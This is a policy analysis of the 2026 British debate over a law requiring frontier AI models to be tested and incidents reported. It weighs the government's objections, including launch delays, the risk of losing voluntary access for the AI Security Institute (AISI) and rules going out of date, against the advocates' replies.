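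In 2026 the human rights committee, the business committee and Sobel also agreed that a public body should have a legal right to examine powerful models. Kyle had once supported a more limited measure, saying he would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome. The government could have started with a modest bill in this area and left the argument about bans for another year.

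Ministers first had to settle their own disagreements. In October 2026, Breese described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### The case against a law

Ministers may also have held back because they thought a law would do more harm than good. They had three main arguments, none of them unreasonable.

**Few frontier models are trained in Britain.** A British rule on training would therefore miss most of the work it was meant to control. Advocates reply that Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever the company trained it. This works if companies consider the British market worth the testing. Otherwise, they may launch in Britain late or not at all.

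Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. She thinks such delays are dangerous as well as expensive, because companies need the newest models to find security flaws in their software before attackers do. That week, somebody using OpenAI's tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites.

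This is the best practical objection to a testing law, but judging by the figures, such a law would probably delay fewer launches than Smith implies. Britain had its 7% without a frontier AI law, so other things must have caused those delays. The EU, which has an AI law, was four points worse, and the law may not explain the whole gap. A British testing law might add a few late launches. Whether that is too many depends on how likely the tests are to catch something serious, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

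**Enforcement powers might reduce voluntary access.** Companies let AISI see unreleased models partly because it can't punish them. A minister told peers in January 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). If AISI could block a release, developers might share only what the law required. To address this, the business committee proposed giving the enforcement powers to a different body.

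Advocates could also point out that testers' access to models shrank in 2026 anyway. Anthropic decided not to submit one of its models, and the Trump administration shut out foreign testers for a time. A legal duty would have helped in the first case but much less in the second, because Parliament can't give orders to the American government. Britain could only have banned the sale of untested models in Britain, and British users would then have gone without them.

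**Rules may date quickly.** A threshold based on computing power, for example, might miss a small model that is as capable as last year's biggest. Holmes answered this in 2024 by arguing for rules based on principles. Supporters of a frontier law can go further and propose an act that sets only basic duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents, and lets a regulator decide which models are covered and update the list.

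A law on testing AI models that left the details to secondary legislation would, like Holmes's bill, ask Parliament to approve duties before seeing the details. But ministers had accepted this drawback by October 2026. Their clause on AI incidents in the cyber security bill creates a power and leaves the details to secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. It is hard to see why the government couldn't write a law on testing models in the same way.

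The objections are therefore strong against a British ban on training and weaker against compulsory testing and incident reporting. In October, Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government tabled its amendment a week later, which addresses part of her complaint, but a developer that released an unsafe model against Narayan's advice would still not have broken a frontier AI law.
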